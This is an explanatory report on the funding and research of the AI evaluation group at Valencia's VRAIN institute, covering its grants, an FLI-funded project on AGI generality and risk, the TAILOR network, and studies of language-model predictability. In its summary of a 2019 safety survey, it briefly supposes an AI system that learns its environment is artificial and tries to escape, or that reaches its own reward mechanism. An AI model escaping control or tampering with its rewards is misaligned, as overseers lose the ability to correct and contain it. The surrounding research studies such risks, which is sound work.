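# VRAIN's AI evaluation group: its European networks and research funding

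## The Valencia group and the kinds of support it receives

VRAIN's AI evaluation group is a team of computer scientists at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), a public technical university in Spain. AI evaluation means testing AI systems to learn what they can do, how reliably, and with what risks. The group's best-known member, José Hernández-Orallo, has worked on measuring machine intelligence since the late 1990s. The group has received support from several kinds of sources, often at the same time: Spanish and Valencian public grants, European Union programmes, the research office of the US Air Force, companies such as Microsoft, and philanthropies such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and funds research on them.

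### A small team in a large institute

VRAIN, the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is much bigger than its AI evaluation team. Six research groups at UPV formed the institute in April 2019, and a software engineering centre joined them in 2020, according to VRAIN's *Three Decades of AI Research*. The Valencian government recognised it as a university research institute in June 2021. It now has eight research groups. VRAIN's *2022 Annual Report* lists 119 members, and its *Overview* gives a current figure of more than 176 researchers.

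VRAIN's evaluation researchers belong to Extensions of Logic Programming (ELP), one of its eight groups, which is known mainly for proving properties of software and security protocols. They form a subgroup called Data Mining, Machine Intelligence and Inductive Programming (DMIP). María José Ramírez-Quintana, who was VRAIN's secretary general at the time of the 2022 report, co-founded this line of work in 1997. Its first aim was to extend inductive logic programming, a way of learning logical rules from examples, to other programming languages. By 2018, DMIP's members described their focus as evaluating machine learning and machine intelligence systems.

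Cèsar Ferri and Fernando Martínez-Plumed are also long-standing members. Martínez-Plumed worked for a time at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, and is now an associate professor at UPV. Younger researchers include Wout Schellaert, whose doctoral work is on anticipating what AI systems will be able to do, and Behzad Mehrbakhsh, who completed a thesis in April 2026 on contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data.

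DMIP is a team within ELP and takes part in many of its projects, so grants with titles about logic and software security support papers on measuring AI.

Hernández-Orallo's home page now lists him as director of research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and as a professor in Valencia, on partial leave. He spent the academic year 2017–2018 on sabbatical at CFI and then became an associate fellow there, according to his older CFI profile, *José Hernández-Orallo*.

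A grant for work Hernández-Orallo leads may therefore be held at either university. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, pays for a project at CFI on testing AI agents at data science, which he runs with Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Lucy Cheke. The survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) is presumably part of this project. In its funding acknowledgement, two co-authors with the initials IT and LP credit Open Philanthropy, while Hernández-Orallo credits only Valencian, Spanish and EU money, including a Spanish grant called "Towards Predictable AI". Counting the grants at only one university would miss either the Open Philanthropy money, which is at Cambridge, or everything Hernández-Orallo personally declared.

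### Measurement before the grants

The team was interested in measurement before it received FLI's support or the later European network money. Part of this interest was practical. In a presentation of July 2009, the members of DMIP already listed model evaluation among their research areas, along with ROC analysis, which examines the trade-off between a classifier's correct detections and its false alarms. The interest also came from Hernández-Orallo's own work. In papers of 1998 and 2000, he had tried to define intelligence, and to build tests for it, using algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. With this measure, a tester can derive a question's difficulty mathematically, without first trying it on people.

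A grant from Spain's science ministry let him take the second idea further in a project called Anytime Universal Intelligence, or anYnt, which ran from September 2009 to December 2011. It was one of 14 proposals accepted out of 98, according to the team's project page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*. The other members were David Dowe of Monash University in Australia, María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda of the Universidad Complutense in Madrid, and two research assistants in Valencia.

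The tests were to be "universal", meaning that the same test should work for a person, an ape, a robot or a group of any of these. They were also to be "anytime", meaning that the examiner could stop early with a rough estimate or continue for a better one. Javier Insa Cabrera, one of the assistants, built a prototype and described it in detail in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (2010). The software generates a small artificial world in which the subject, human or program, observes, acts and collects rewards, and then computes a score. Many randomly generated worlds do not separate capable subjects from incapable ones, so the project also had to work out which worlds to use. In 2011 the team used such a test to compare people with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and reward.

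According to Insa Cabrera, existing tests did not serve the purpose. Psychometric tests rely on the test-taker being human, and very simple programs can get misleadingly high scores on them. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures how humanlike the machine is more than how intelligent it is, gives no graded score and needs a human judge.

The ministry's Explora programme funded risky and possibly heterodox research whose feasibility was in doubt, and its evaluators found anYnt daring enough to qualify. The idea predated the grant. Hernández-Orallo's proposal dates from March 2009, and its roots go back a decade further. The theoretical paper *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) reached the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on 16 December 2009, barely three months into the grant, so much of the theory was probably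 in hand when the grant began. The money visibly paid for labour, as Insa Cabrera, until then a student doing his final-year project, won a paid post on anYnt in 2010.

### From task scores to abilities

Over the next few years Hernández-Orallo turned from building one universal test to criticising how the whole field tests its systems. He set out the argument in a lecture of 2014, which he revised as *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016). Most AI research, he argued, aims at machines that perform particular tasks, and researchers accordingly measure performance on those tasks. The usual score is an average:

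Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every problem μ in M

Here π is the system, M the set of problems, p(μ) the weight of each problem, and E[R(π, μ)] the system's expected result on it. The number depends on M and p as much as on the system. He noted that if researchers choose the problems used to test their own method, the result can be closer to a best case than an average. A high score may also reflect what programmers built in. For example, he credited the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov to the team behind Deep Blue, helped by a powerful computer.

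He accepted task scores for specialised systems, provided that testers chose the problems properly. He argued that systems meant to handle problems they have never met need "ability-oriented evaluation", which tests what they can do or learn. He considered several methods, including adapting human and animal tests and generating exercises from algorithmic information theory, and proposed to unite them under the name "universal psychometrics". His book *The Measure of All Minds* followed in 2017.

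The group's later work relies on two terms from this shift. A capability is what a system can do, as distinct from its score on one test, and is inferred from how it handles tasks of increasing difficulty. Generality is how evenly the system's success is spread over different kinds of task, regardless of how high its scores are. Suppose a test has fifty verbal and fifty spatial problems, each half running from easy to hard. One system solves every verbal problem and no spatial one. Another solves the easier half of each. Both score 50%, but the second is far more general, and a user can predict its failures much better because they begin at a certain level of difficulty in both subjects. In *Extensions of Logic Programming*, VRAIN now describes the aim of this research line as finding a profile of capabilities instead of average performance.

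Hernández-Orallo's stated purpose has hardly changed over time. In an interview with Barbara Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (2025), he said his mission is to understand intelligence, with measurement as the main scientific tool.

### What different kinds of support let a funder decide

Support for research comes with very different amounts of say for whoever provides it. The group has received at least five kinds.

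With a project grant, researchers propose a piece of work and the funder pays for people, equipment and travel. The funder has influence mostly at the start, when it sets the theme of the call and chooses among proposals. After that, a broader grant constrains the researchers less. anYnt had one subject, while some of ELP's grants cover a whole group for several years under a general heading.

A network grant pays many institutions to work together through meetings, staff exchanges and joint research plans. The funder decides the broad theme and the members, but usually plays little part in choosing individual papers. The main example here is TAILOR, an EU-funded network on trustworthy AI. Vicent Botti, VRAIN's director, led Valencia's part in it.

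A research-stay fellowship sends one person to work elsewhere for some months. The funder approves the person and the host, but seldom the results. The choice of host can still matter a good deal, because it determines who the visitor's next co-authors are likely to be.

Expert contracts give the paying body the most control. That body defines the job, pays for a named person's time, and can normally specify what the person must deliver and when.

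Some companies let researchers use their AI models without charge, or give them credit to run them. This access doesn't cover salaries, but it may matter more than a modest grant to a group that tests AI systems. The company decides which models the researchers can study, for how long and sometimes on what conditions. Hernández-Orallo had a project in Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Models Research programme, which gives academics this kind of access.

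### One acknowledgement taken apart

In practice, the group's work can draw on several kinds of support at once. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), a short workshop paper by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and the group's Cambridge collaborators Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, lists properties of AI systems that bear on safety. Its acknowledgement has eleven entries, assigned to individual authors by initials. The ELP Group's *ELP Projects before 2020* gives titles and leaders for several of them.

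| Support | Kind | Author or authors |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish economy ministry and EU regional funds: logic-based software methods | Project grant | Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed |
| Valencian government: SmartLogic, on software security and performance | Project grant to an "excellence" group | Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed |
| US Air Force Office of Scientific Research: transparency and privacy in machine learning | Project grant | Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed |
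| INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute: aid for advanced research teams | Project grant, broadly | Martínez-Plumed |
| UPV's own research programme | Internal grant | Martínez-Plumed |
| JRC: HUMAINT project | Expert contract | Martínez-Plumed |
| Spanish education ministry: Salvador de Madariaga grant for a stay at CFI | Research-stay fellowship | Hernández-Orallo |
| Valencian government: BEST grant for another stay at CFI | Research-stay fellowship | Hernández-Orallo |
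| FLI: risks of different paradigms of artificial general intelligence | Project grant | Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Leverhulme Trust: grant to CFI | Core funding for a centre | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | Grant, purpose not given | Ó hÉigeartaigh |

Two of the five kinds of support are absent, because TAILOR had not yet begun and a survey of this sort needs no access to models. The Leverhulme grant fits none of the five because it paid for a whole centre.

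The JRC contract was Martínez-Plumed's alone, and Hernández-Orallo was the only one of the paper's two Valencia authors with FLI support. María José Ramírez-Quintana, who is not one of the paper's authors, led the Air Force project, which was about how to reconcile transparency with privacy in machine learning. Among the Valencia authors' grants with a known title, FLI's is the only one whose title refers to the risks of AI.

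Such a list shows what support a paper's authors declared. It links people to funders at a known date and often reveals overlaps that no funder's own publicity would mention. The details can be slightly wrong, however. The authors gave the Air Force award number as ending in 0287, which is Ramírez-Quintana's project. The university repository's project field has 0286, a cryptography project under another ELP researcher, Santiago Escobar, so anyone who relied on that field would connect the paper with the wrong research.

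The list gives no amounts or shares. A fellowship that paid for months in Cambridge takes up about as much space as a group grant that perhaps covered a conference fee. Funders commonly require grantees to name them, so authors have reason to include any grant that was running at the time, however loosely related. Gaps are just as hard to interpret, since Avin's lack of an entry doesn't mean that nobody paid him.

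Influence is even harder to establish from an acknowledgement. It doesn't show whether the authors would have written the same paper without the grant, or whether the funder steered them towards a subject or chose people already working on it. Answering those questions takes dates and documents from outside the paper. One such source is PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, which lists a chapter on mapping and comparing kinds of intelligence in a 2017 conference volume, with Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Avin among its authors. ELP dates the FLI project from 2018, so the collaboration between Valencia and Cambridge started before FLI's money arrived, though the two fellowships for stays at CFI may well have helped to start it.

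## The Future of Life Institute grant and generality as a safety question

The FLI grant in that acknowledgement, RFP2-152, supported a project called "Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match or outdo people at every kind of mental task. The Future of Life Institute's entry under that title (2023) lists a recommended $220,000 and one primary investigator, Hernández-Orallo, at the University of Cambridge. The entry of the same title from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists two principal investigators, Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The award announcement, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018), mentions Valencia only through Hernández-Orallo's UPV email address. Strictly speaking, the grant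 was therefore a Cambridge one, although a Valencia professor led it.

### What FLI asked for

The project answered the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) second call for proposals, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017). The first round, in 2015, had funded a wide mix of AI safety topics. By the end of 2017, FLI judged that other funders were covering near-term problems, and it restricted the new round to AGI. Applicants had to address safe AGI directly or explain why their work was a necessary step towards it. Research aimed at making AI more capable was ineligible.

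FLI also wanted work that ordinary funders would pass over. It warned that a proposal suited to the US National Science Foundation would generally be a poor candidate. In answer to a hypothetical applicant who hoped to repackage a mainstream research programme, FLI said it would not fund such proposals and would not renew one that had been funded by mistake.

Conn reported that FLI selected ten projects in July 2018 and divided among them $2 million of the $10 million that Elon Musk had pledged to AI safety research. Hernández-Orallo's share was about a ninth. FLI recommended the grants to a fund it advised at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made them to the researchers' institutions. Projects could run for up to three years, from September 2018 to August 2021. Grantees on multi-year awards had to report on their progress, and a committee could then raise, cut or end the funding.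 On paper, this gave FLI more say after the award than a funder has with a typical project grant.

### Breadth as a possible source of risk

The project started from the suspicion that at least two properties of an AI system, how well it performs and how broad its abilities are, should be considered separately. People who worry about advanced AI often combine them into a single scale of intelligence, with danger increasing along it. CSER contrasts a machine translation system, which does one job, with a home assistant that takes on more and more of its owner's daily tasks. The assistant may be no better at any task than a specialised program, but it can go wrong in many more ways. If breadth brings its own risk, designers might limit one property while keeping the other.

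The proposal turned this into three research questions:

1. Should researchers define generality by tasks, by goals or by dominance, and how does it relate to capability, computing resources and risk?
2. What safe trade-offs exist between general systems of limited capability and narrower systems of higher capability, and how do these bear on the efficiency and risks of automation?
3. Could "breadth growth" replace the idea of a sudden explosion in performance, and would that point to safer ways of building powerful systems?

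The investigators planned to ask all three questions about many AI paradigms, from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to brain-inspired designs. CSER promised a "systematic cartography" of AGI's risks.

### Mapping the systems that safety research covers

The early work dealt with the paradigms more than with generality. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2019), whose funders appear in the table above, begins with ten characteristics that safety researchers already had reason to worry about. Some are internal, such as whether a system runs for long periods without a reset, which gives it time to drift from its design. Others concern its surroundings, such as whether it can reach the mechanism that generates its rewards, or whether an operator can interrupt it.

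They then look more widely, under eight headings that run from types of interaction to types of achievement. Under interaction, for example, they sort systems into those with inputs, outputs, both or neither, and look for hazards even in the cases that seem harmless. A system with inputs and no outputs might learn from watching television that its own environment is artificial, and try to escape. An "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, could be any of several kinds of system, depending on whether it waits its turn or can send information at any moment. They object that most safety research has assumed one kind of system, a reinforcement learner that takes turns with its environment, and that the results might not apply to other kinds. They concede that their scheme doesn't fully consider performance, autonomy or generality, so although the paper credits the grant, it mostly leaves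 out generality, the grant's central concept.

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried to measure the imbalance. They split paradigms into artefacts (roughly, the kinds of system people build) and techniques (the methods they build them with). Using research and media documents from AI Topics, an archive run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), they examined how safety research is spread over the two categories. They found that safety research leaned heavily towards certain paradigms and did too little to anticipate future ones. They called on safety researchers to state which artefacts and techniques a given problem applies to, so that gaps would become visible. Document counts are a rough measure for this because they track what people write about. A paradigm with few safety papers may be neglected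 or may simply pose few problems.

The link between *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* and the grant is an inference, since neither Cambridge's listing nor the paper's record in the JRC's repository names a funder. But the paper's subject closely fits the proposal, and four of its five authors wrote the 2019 survey.

### Generality, capability and control on a grid

Generality itself became prominent in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a position paper for a workshop in February 2020. Burden and Hernández-Orallo name FLI as the funder of the work, then mention Spanish, EU and Valencian support. John Burden was still a doctoral student at York at the time, and started as the project's postdoctoral researcher that July.

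Their basic tool is the agent characteristic curve, which plots a system's success rate against problem difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve, which, unlike an average score, does not fall when a tester adds impossibly hard problems. Generality is how steeply the curve falls. A system that solves nearly every problem up to some difficulty and then fails abruptly is more general than one with the same capability whose success rate declines gradually. The third factor, control, is how deliberately and reliably the system acts. They measure it as low entropy, meaning that the system visits a predictable set of states on its way to the goal.

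Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that generality can both increase and reduce risk. A system that can do more kinds of task takes longer to check for safety, but it is also easier to anticipate, since its user can rely on it for all the easy tasks. Both low and very high capability are also dangerous, because incompetent systems fail at their duties and nobody less able can fully predict what very capable ones will do.

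They illustrate this with a toy grid world that has a goal, a time limit and pits that permanently trap the agent. The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the chance that a randomly wandering agent reaches the goal in time, and risk is the probability of falling into a pit. They claim that more control means less risk, because an agent that strays less from a successful path has fewer chances to hit a pit. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because their measure of control averages only over grids where the agent will probably succeed, while their measure of risk also covers grids where it will probably fail. They report no experiments on the grid that would settle the question.

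At least one paper from outside the group, the engineering survey *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), cites the three factors as a way to characterise a system's safety problems. It also criticises AI safety research of this kind for concentrating on agents in artificial environments and leaving a gap in work on physical robots.

After Burden joined, the project did run experiments, though on a different question. For *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms in SafeLife, a test environment derived from Conway's Game of Life in which agents must reach their goals without damaging their surroundings. They looked for links between common performance metrics and the damage the agents did.

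### The generality metric

"Steepness" was still a loose idea in 2020, and real curves are often too jagged to have a meaningful slope. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, replaced it with a formula. Let ψ(h) be a system's success rate on problems of difficulty h, from 0 to 1. Capability is the area under the curve, as before:

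Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity, the moment, gives more weight to success on harder problems:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the problems the system solves. If it solves everything up to a certain level and nothing beyond, that average is exactly half of Ψ. Any success further out pushes the average up. The spread S measures the excess, and generality Γ is its reciprocal:

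S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 / S

Suppose difficulty in the verbal and spatial test runs from 0 to 10. The system that solves the easier half of both subjects has a curve that stays at 1 up to difficulty 5 and then drops to 0. The system that solves every verbal problem and no spatial one has a flat curve at 0.5. A third system, whose success rate falls steadily from 1 to 0, lies between them.

| System | Capability Ψ | Moment M | Spread S | Generality Γ |
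|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the easier half of both subjects | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Declines steadily with difficulty | 5 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Solves all verbal, no spatial problems | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |

All three have the same capability. The first is perfectly general, meaning that if it solves a problem, it also solves every easier one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that this makes its behaviour predictable. The metric also needs no comparison group. Psychologists' measure of general intelligence, the *g* factor, describes how test results correlate across a population and does not measure how general one individual is.

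To compare tests with different scales, the researchers convert spread into a normalised generality between −1 and 1, on which a flat curve scores 0. Their printed formula takes the square root of a negative number for any system above 0, so it needs a sign convention. They applied the measure to people, rats, apes, chess programs, video game players and image classifiers. On letter series, where the test-taker works out missing letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people. The programs solved some hard series but missed easy ones that followed other patterns.

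Across 13 comparisons, the authors found little sign that capability comes at the expense of generality. The clearest exception was a correlation of −0.32 in one of two analyses of programs that classify iris flowers. The strongest positive correlation was 0.92, for object recognition, but the authors acknowledge that it may be a product of the experimental set-up.

The metric measures consistency up to a level of difficulty but does not account for subject matter, which limits its use for the original safety question. A system that guesses and is right half the time, whatever the difficulty, scores the same as the verbal specialist. The iris classifiers, which only sort flowers into three species, averaged 0.75 or 0.84 depending on the difficulty measure, compared with 0.31 for people solving mazes. Burden and Hernández-Orallo had already noted that their version did not capture performance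 over very different areas. To find out whether a home assistant is broader than a translator, a tester must therefore choose problems from a wide range of subjects and find a measure of difficulty that works for all of them.

In the funding statement, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues attribute FLI's support to Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, alongside several other grants, including TAILOR.

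### The workshops

Members of the project also helped to build SafeAI, a series of AI safety workshops held with AAAI's annual conference. The series began in Honolulu in January 2019, and its third edition, in 2021, drew 44 submissions. *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) lists eight organisers, including Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Richard Mallah of FLI, safety engineers and a researcher from Lockheed Martin. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2021) lists the same eight. A sister series, AISafety, ran with IJCAI, another large AI conference, and shared several organisers, including Mallah.

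SafeAI was broader than FLI's call, covering short-term and long-term risks, software architecture and industrial experience. The University of York's *SafeAI 2020 AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* lists how to evaluate AI systems by their potential risks as one of the questions for 2020, which is close to the Valencia group's interest. Both the grid paper and the SafeLife paper appeared at SafeAI.

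FLI's call allowed grantees to spend money on workshops, but nothing in the organisers' material connects SafeAI to RFP2-152. Mallah's role shows regular contact between FLI and the two investigators, but it does not show that FLI funded SafeAI.

### How much FLI changed

Hernández-Orallo evidently shares some of FLI's concern about advanced AI. In March 2023 he signed FLI's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But he signed almost five years after the award, and conviction could explain his decision as easily as funding could.

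The FLI grant had much less influence on the measurement programme. The 2021 paper's letter series come from a test that Hernández-Orallo published in 2000. Their difficulty measure comes from the same algorithmic information theory he was using in the 1990s. One of the paper's comparisons between people and machines reuses results from 2011, the period of the anYnt project. The proposal's measure of one individual's generality, separate from capability, was new, and so was the attempt to tie it to risk. It would therefore be too harsh to call the proposal a recasting of an existing programme, which FLI said it would refuse. FLI also expected some continuity, since it asked applicants to explain how their proposal fitted their current research.

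The 2021 paper says little about safety. It suggests in passing that measuring generality could help produce systems that are safer and still general, and it also offers its results as a reason "why we should aim at generality in AI research". That recommendation is odd in work funded under a call that excluded the pursuit of capability, even if the paper treats generality and capability as separate.

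FLI most clearly influenced the group's choice of problems and its staffing. The grant created Burden's post, and the grid paper, which names FLI first, is entirely about risk. The collaboration with Cambridge, which began before the grant, could instead explain the turn towards safety.

The project did best on its first question. It defined generality by difficulty, which was not among the answers the question listed, and showed that generality and capability can vary separately. Its account of how generality relates to risk rested only on argument. On the second question, the 2021 results cast some doubt on the assumption that designers must usually trade generality against capability, but none of the four main papers identifies which combinations are safe or explains what they would mean for automation. The third question, about growth in breadth as an alternative to an explosion in performance,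 seems to have been dropped. The project also did not join the two parts of its promised cartography. The surveys mapped paradigms with little attention to generality, and the metric papers did not measure generality paradigm by paradigm.

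## TAILOR and the group's work for the European Commission

The funding statement of the 2021 generality paper lists both TAILOR and FLI. FLI funded one project with three research questions, while TAILOR was a network of dozens of research centres. The European Union funded the network to build the scientific basis for trustworthy AI, meaning systems that are safe, fair and explainable and that respect privacy. TAILOR's members blamed part of the public's distrust of AI on opaque methods that rely only on data. They wanted to combine machine learning with optimisation and logical reasoning.

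### How the network operated

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, funded TAILOR. VRAIN announced the project with a budget of 12 million euros and 55 partners, four of them Spanish. CORDIS, the Commission's research database, now lists 58 participants, but its report on the project's first 18 months, *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, mentions 54 partners in 20 countries. Around 100 other laboratories joined the wider network. TAILOR ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, according to *H2020*, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's entry for the project.

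The partners divided their research into five programmes: trustworthiness, unifying AI paradigms, deciding and learning how to act, reasoning and learning in social settings, and automating AI development. A Connectivity Fund, open to partners and other network members, paid for joint projects and long research visits. The network also organised training and joint supervision of doctoral students.

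TAILOR, itself funded by a Commission grant, also produced a plan for future research, the *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*. The first draft covers 2022 to 2030 and is meant to influence what the Commission funds next. Its editors sent a questionnaire to the leaders of the research programmes, received too few contributions, and held workshops instead. The draft calls for ways to measure whether AI systems comply with the principles of trustworthy AI, which is close to the Valencia group's interests.

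The pandemic kept the partners from meeting in person for the first 18 months. They still produced more than 100 scientific articles, but CORDIS lists only "more than 14" as the work of two or more partners. Most of the early output therefore came from single institutions, and some of it was probably work they would have done anyway.

### Valencia's place in TAILOR

Vicent Botti was UPV's principal investigator for TAILOR, so VRAIN as a whole was a member, not just the evaluation group. In VRAIN's announcement, Botti complained that many laws govern people's behaviour but very few apply to algorithms, and promised that TAILOR would help bring AI under control.

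Neither VRAIN nor CORDIS gives UPV's share of the budget. An equal split among the 55 partners would have given each about €218,000 over four years. That is close to the FLI grant, but it would have gone to an institute of more than 100 people. The real split was almost certainly uneven, since Linköping University coordinated the network and the Connectivity Fund also needed money.

Within TAILOR, the evaluation group's work fitted best with a task on self-monitoring AI systems, part of the programme on automating AI. Hoos (2020), in *AutoAI (WP 7)*, presented that programme at a TAILOR workshop in the project's first week. The programme aimed to automate the laborious and error-prone parts of building AI, so that non-experts could create predictable and robust systems. Leiden University, where Holger Hoos worked, led the self-monitoring task and one other, while Freiburg, Inria and Eindhoven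 led the remaining three. Neither Hoos's presentation nor TAILOR's slides for a seminar near the end of the project, which list the same five tasks, mention UPV, so it evidently led none of them. UPV may have joined one as an ordinary member, but the only evidence for that is the similarity of subject.

### An article with both TAILOR and FLI support

A joint article is firmer evidence of contact with Hoos's programme. Hoos and Hernández-Orallo wrote *Automating Data Science* (De Bie, De Raedt et al., 2022) with four others. It examines how much of a data scientist's work software could take over.

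They sort the work by how open-ended it is and how much it depends on knowledge of the subject. Building a predictive model is a precisely specified task, and software already does much of it by choosing algorithms and tuning their settings. Preparing the data, which by one estimate takes 80% of the human effort, has proved harder to automate. Exploring data to find which questions are worth asking is the hardest to automate. For such work, they expect more from assistants that watch for a person's mistakes than from full automation.

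Hernández-Orallo, Hoos and Luc De Raedt each acknowledge funding from TAILOR. Hernández-Orallo also acknowledges FLI's grant RFP2-152, a Spanish grant with EU regional money, a Valencian grant and an MIT-Spain seed fund. The TAILOR funding makes sense because the paper's subject matches the automation programme and the three authors worked in different countries, as the network intended. The other three authors, at Ghent, Irvine and Edinburgh, acknowledge no TAILOR funding, so the collaboration extended beyond the network.

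The article's credit to FLI is harder to explain, because FLI's call required work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which the article does not discuss. The closest it comes is a brief warning that automation may encourage over-reliance and introduce errors that people struggle to detect. Hernández-Orallo probably named the grant because it was supporting him at the time. TAILOR and FLI could each count the article among their publications.

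### Predicting when a system will fail

During the TAILOR years, the evaluation group worked increasingly on predictability, or how well one can tell in advance whether a system will succeed on a given task. The group's main tool is the assessor, a separate model that learns from a system's past test results to predict whether that system will succeed on a new input.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preprint by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, sets out the general idea, which it calls validity prediction. An output is valid if it meets whatever standard matters to the user, such as correctness or safety. The system's own task is the "base" problem, and predicting whether its result will be valid is the "alternative" problem, which is often easier. For example, a passenger may want to know whether a self-driving car will arrive safely without needing to know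 every turn it will make.

The preprint imagines six self-driving systems with the same average validity, 62.5%. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger can avoid the dangerous trips. Two others fail in patterns that neither the road nor the weather explains. The researchers define unpredictability as the error that remains after the best available predictor has done its work:

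Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)], taken over every predictor p̂ in a family F

Here p̂ estimates the validity V of the outcome from the task i, the system s and the user u. S penalises the gap between that estimate and the actual result v. The family F contains only predictors within a certain budget, for example those that use a single feature of the road. A system that one observer is unable to predict can therefore be predictable to another with more data or computing power.

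The group's best worked example concerns data wrangling, the job of putting messy data into a consistent format. In 2022, Lexin Zhou and others in the group gave such tasks to four versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. They trained a small assessor on features of each task and each model, and rejected any task for which it predicted a chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct results rose from 55.2% across all tasks to 69.2% among those accepted.

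GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly more accurate predictor than the assessor for all four versions of the model. For the largest version, its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.096, against 0.125 for the assessor. But GPT-3 has to run before it can report its confidence, while the assessor can reject a task beforehand, which saves computation. According to the preprint, training models on human feedback, as developers did after GPT-3, can also make their stated confidence less trustworthy.

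The researchers recommend weighing predictability against validity, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Someone might reasonably choose a weaker system with well-understood limits over a stronger one whose failures seem random.

Zhou, Casares, Martínez-Plumed and twelve co-authors published the journal version in 2026. They acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy and several Spanish and Valencian grants, but not from TAILOR, which had ended by then. They also declare that FLI supported Hernández-Orallo financially and that OpenAI gave a grant to a Cambridge programme on predictable AI that supports his research.

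### The 2024 study of larger models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), the group's best-known work from this period, examined whether language models were becoming more predictable to their users. It tested 32 models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. *Nature* published it on 25 September 2024, less than a month after TAILOR ended. The dates are consistent with TAILOR having contributed to the paper, but this is unconfirmed.

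The models answered questions in five areas: addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information. The researchers asked each question in 15 natural phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They also asked people how hard they expected the questions to be, and used the replies to put all five areas on one scale of difficulty. They sorted the models' answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, counting refusals and replies that didn't answer the question as avoidant.

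Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. They also gave wrong answers to a larger share of the questions they could not answer correctly, because they stopped avoiding those questions. On average, models did worse on harder questions, but across the five areas, no model had a range of easy questions that users could trust it to answer correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mostly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they could see were difficult.

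The authors therefore used "less reliable" to mean that the errors did not follow a pattern users could learn, rather than that accuracy was lower. They measured this with the generality metric from the FLI project, which they renamed "difficulty concordance". This is perhaps the clearest case of the group putting FLI-supported work to practical use in its later research.

The results are now dated, as the newest language models in the study are from mid-2023. The study also left out systems that use tools or elaborate reasoning. In an accompanying document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the failures still occurred, but not how often.

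Later research on related problems has had mixed results. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires consistency across small changes to a prompt. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller Chinese model, fell from 83.1% to 40%. The stronger model was less consistent than its ordinary score suggested but far more consistent than the weaker one, which goes against a simple reading of the 2024 title.

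Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) gives that title more support. Chakrabarti found that larger models begin their responses with better knowledge, but their mistakes then compound faster as the response goes on. The comparison of how errors grow covered models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading models. Neither study repeats the 2024 experiment, so they do not settle whether today's best models have a safe range of easy questions.

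### Work for the Commission's own scientists

TAILOR let its partners pursue their own research under a broad theme. The group's work with the JRC, the Commission's science service, was more like a supplier's, because the Commission wanted particular information about AI.

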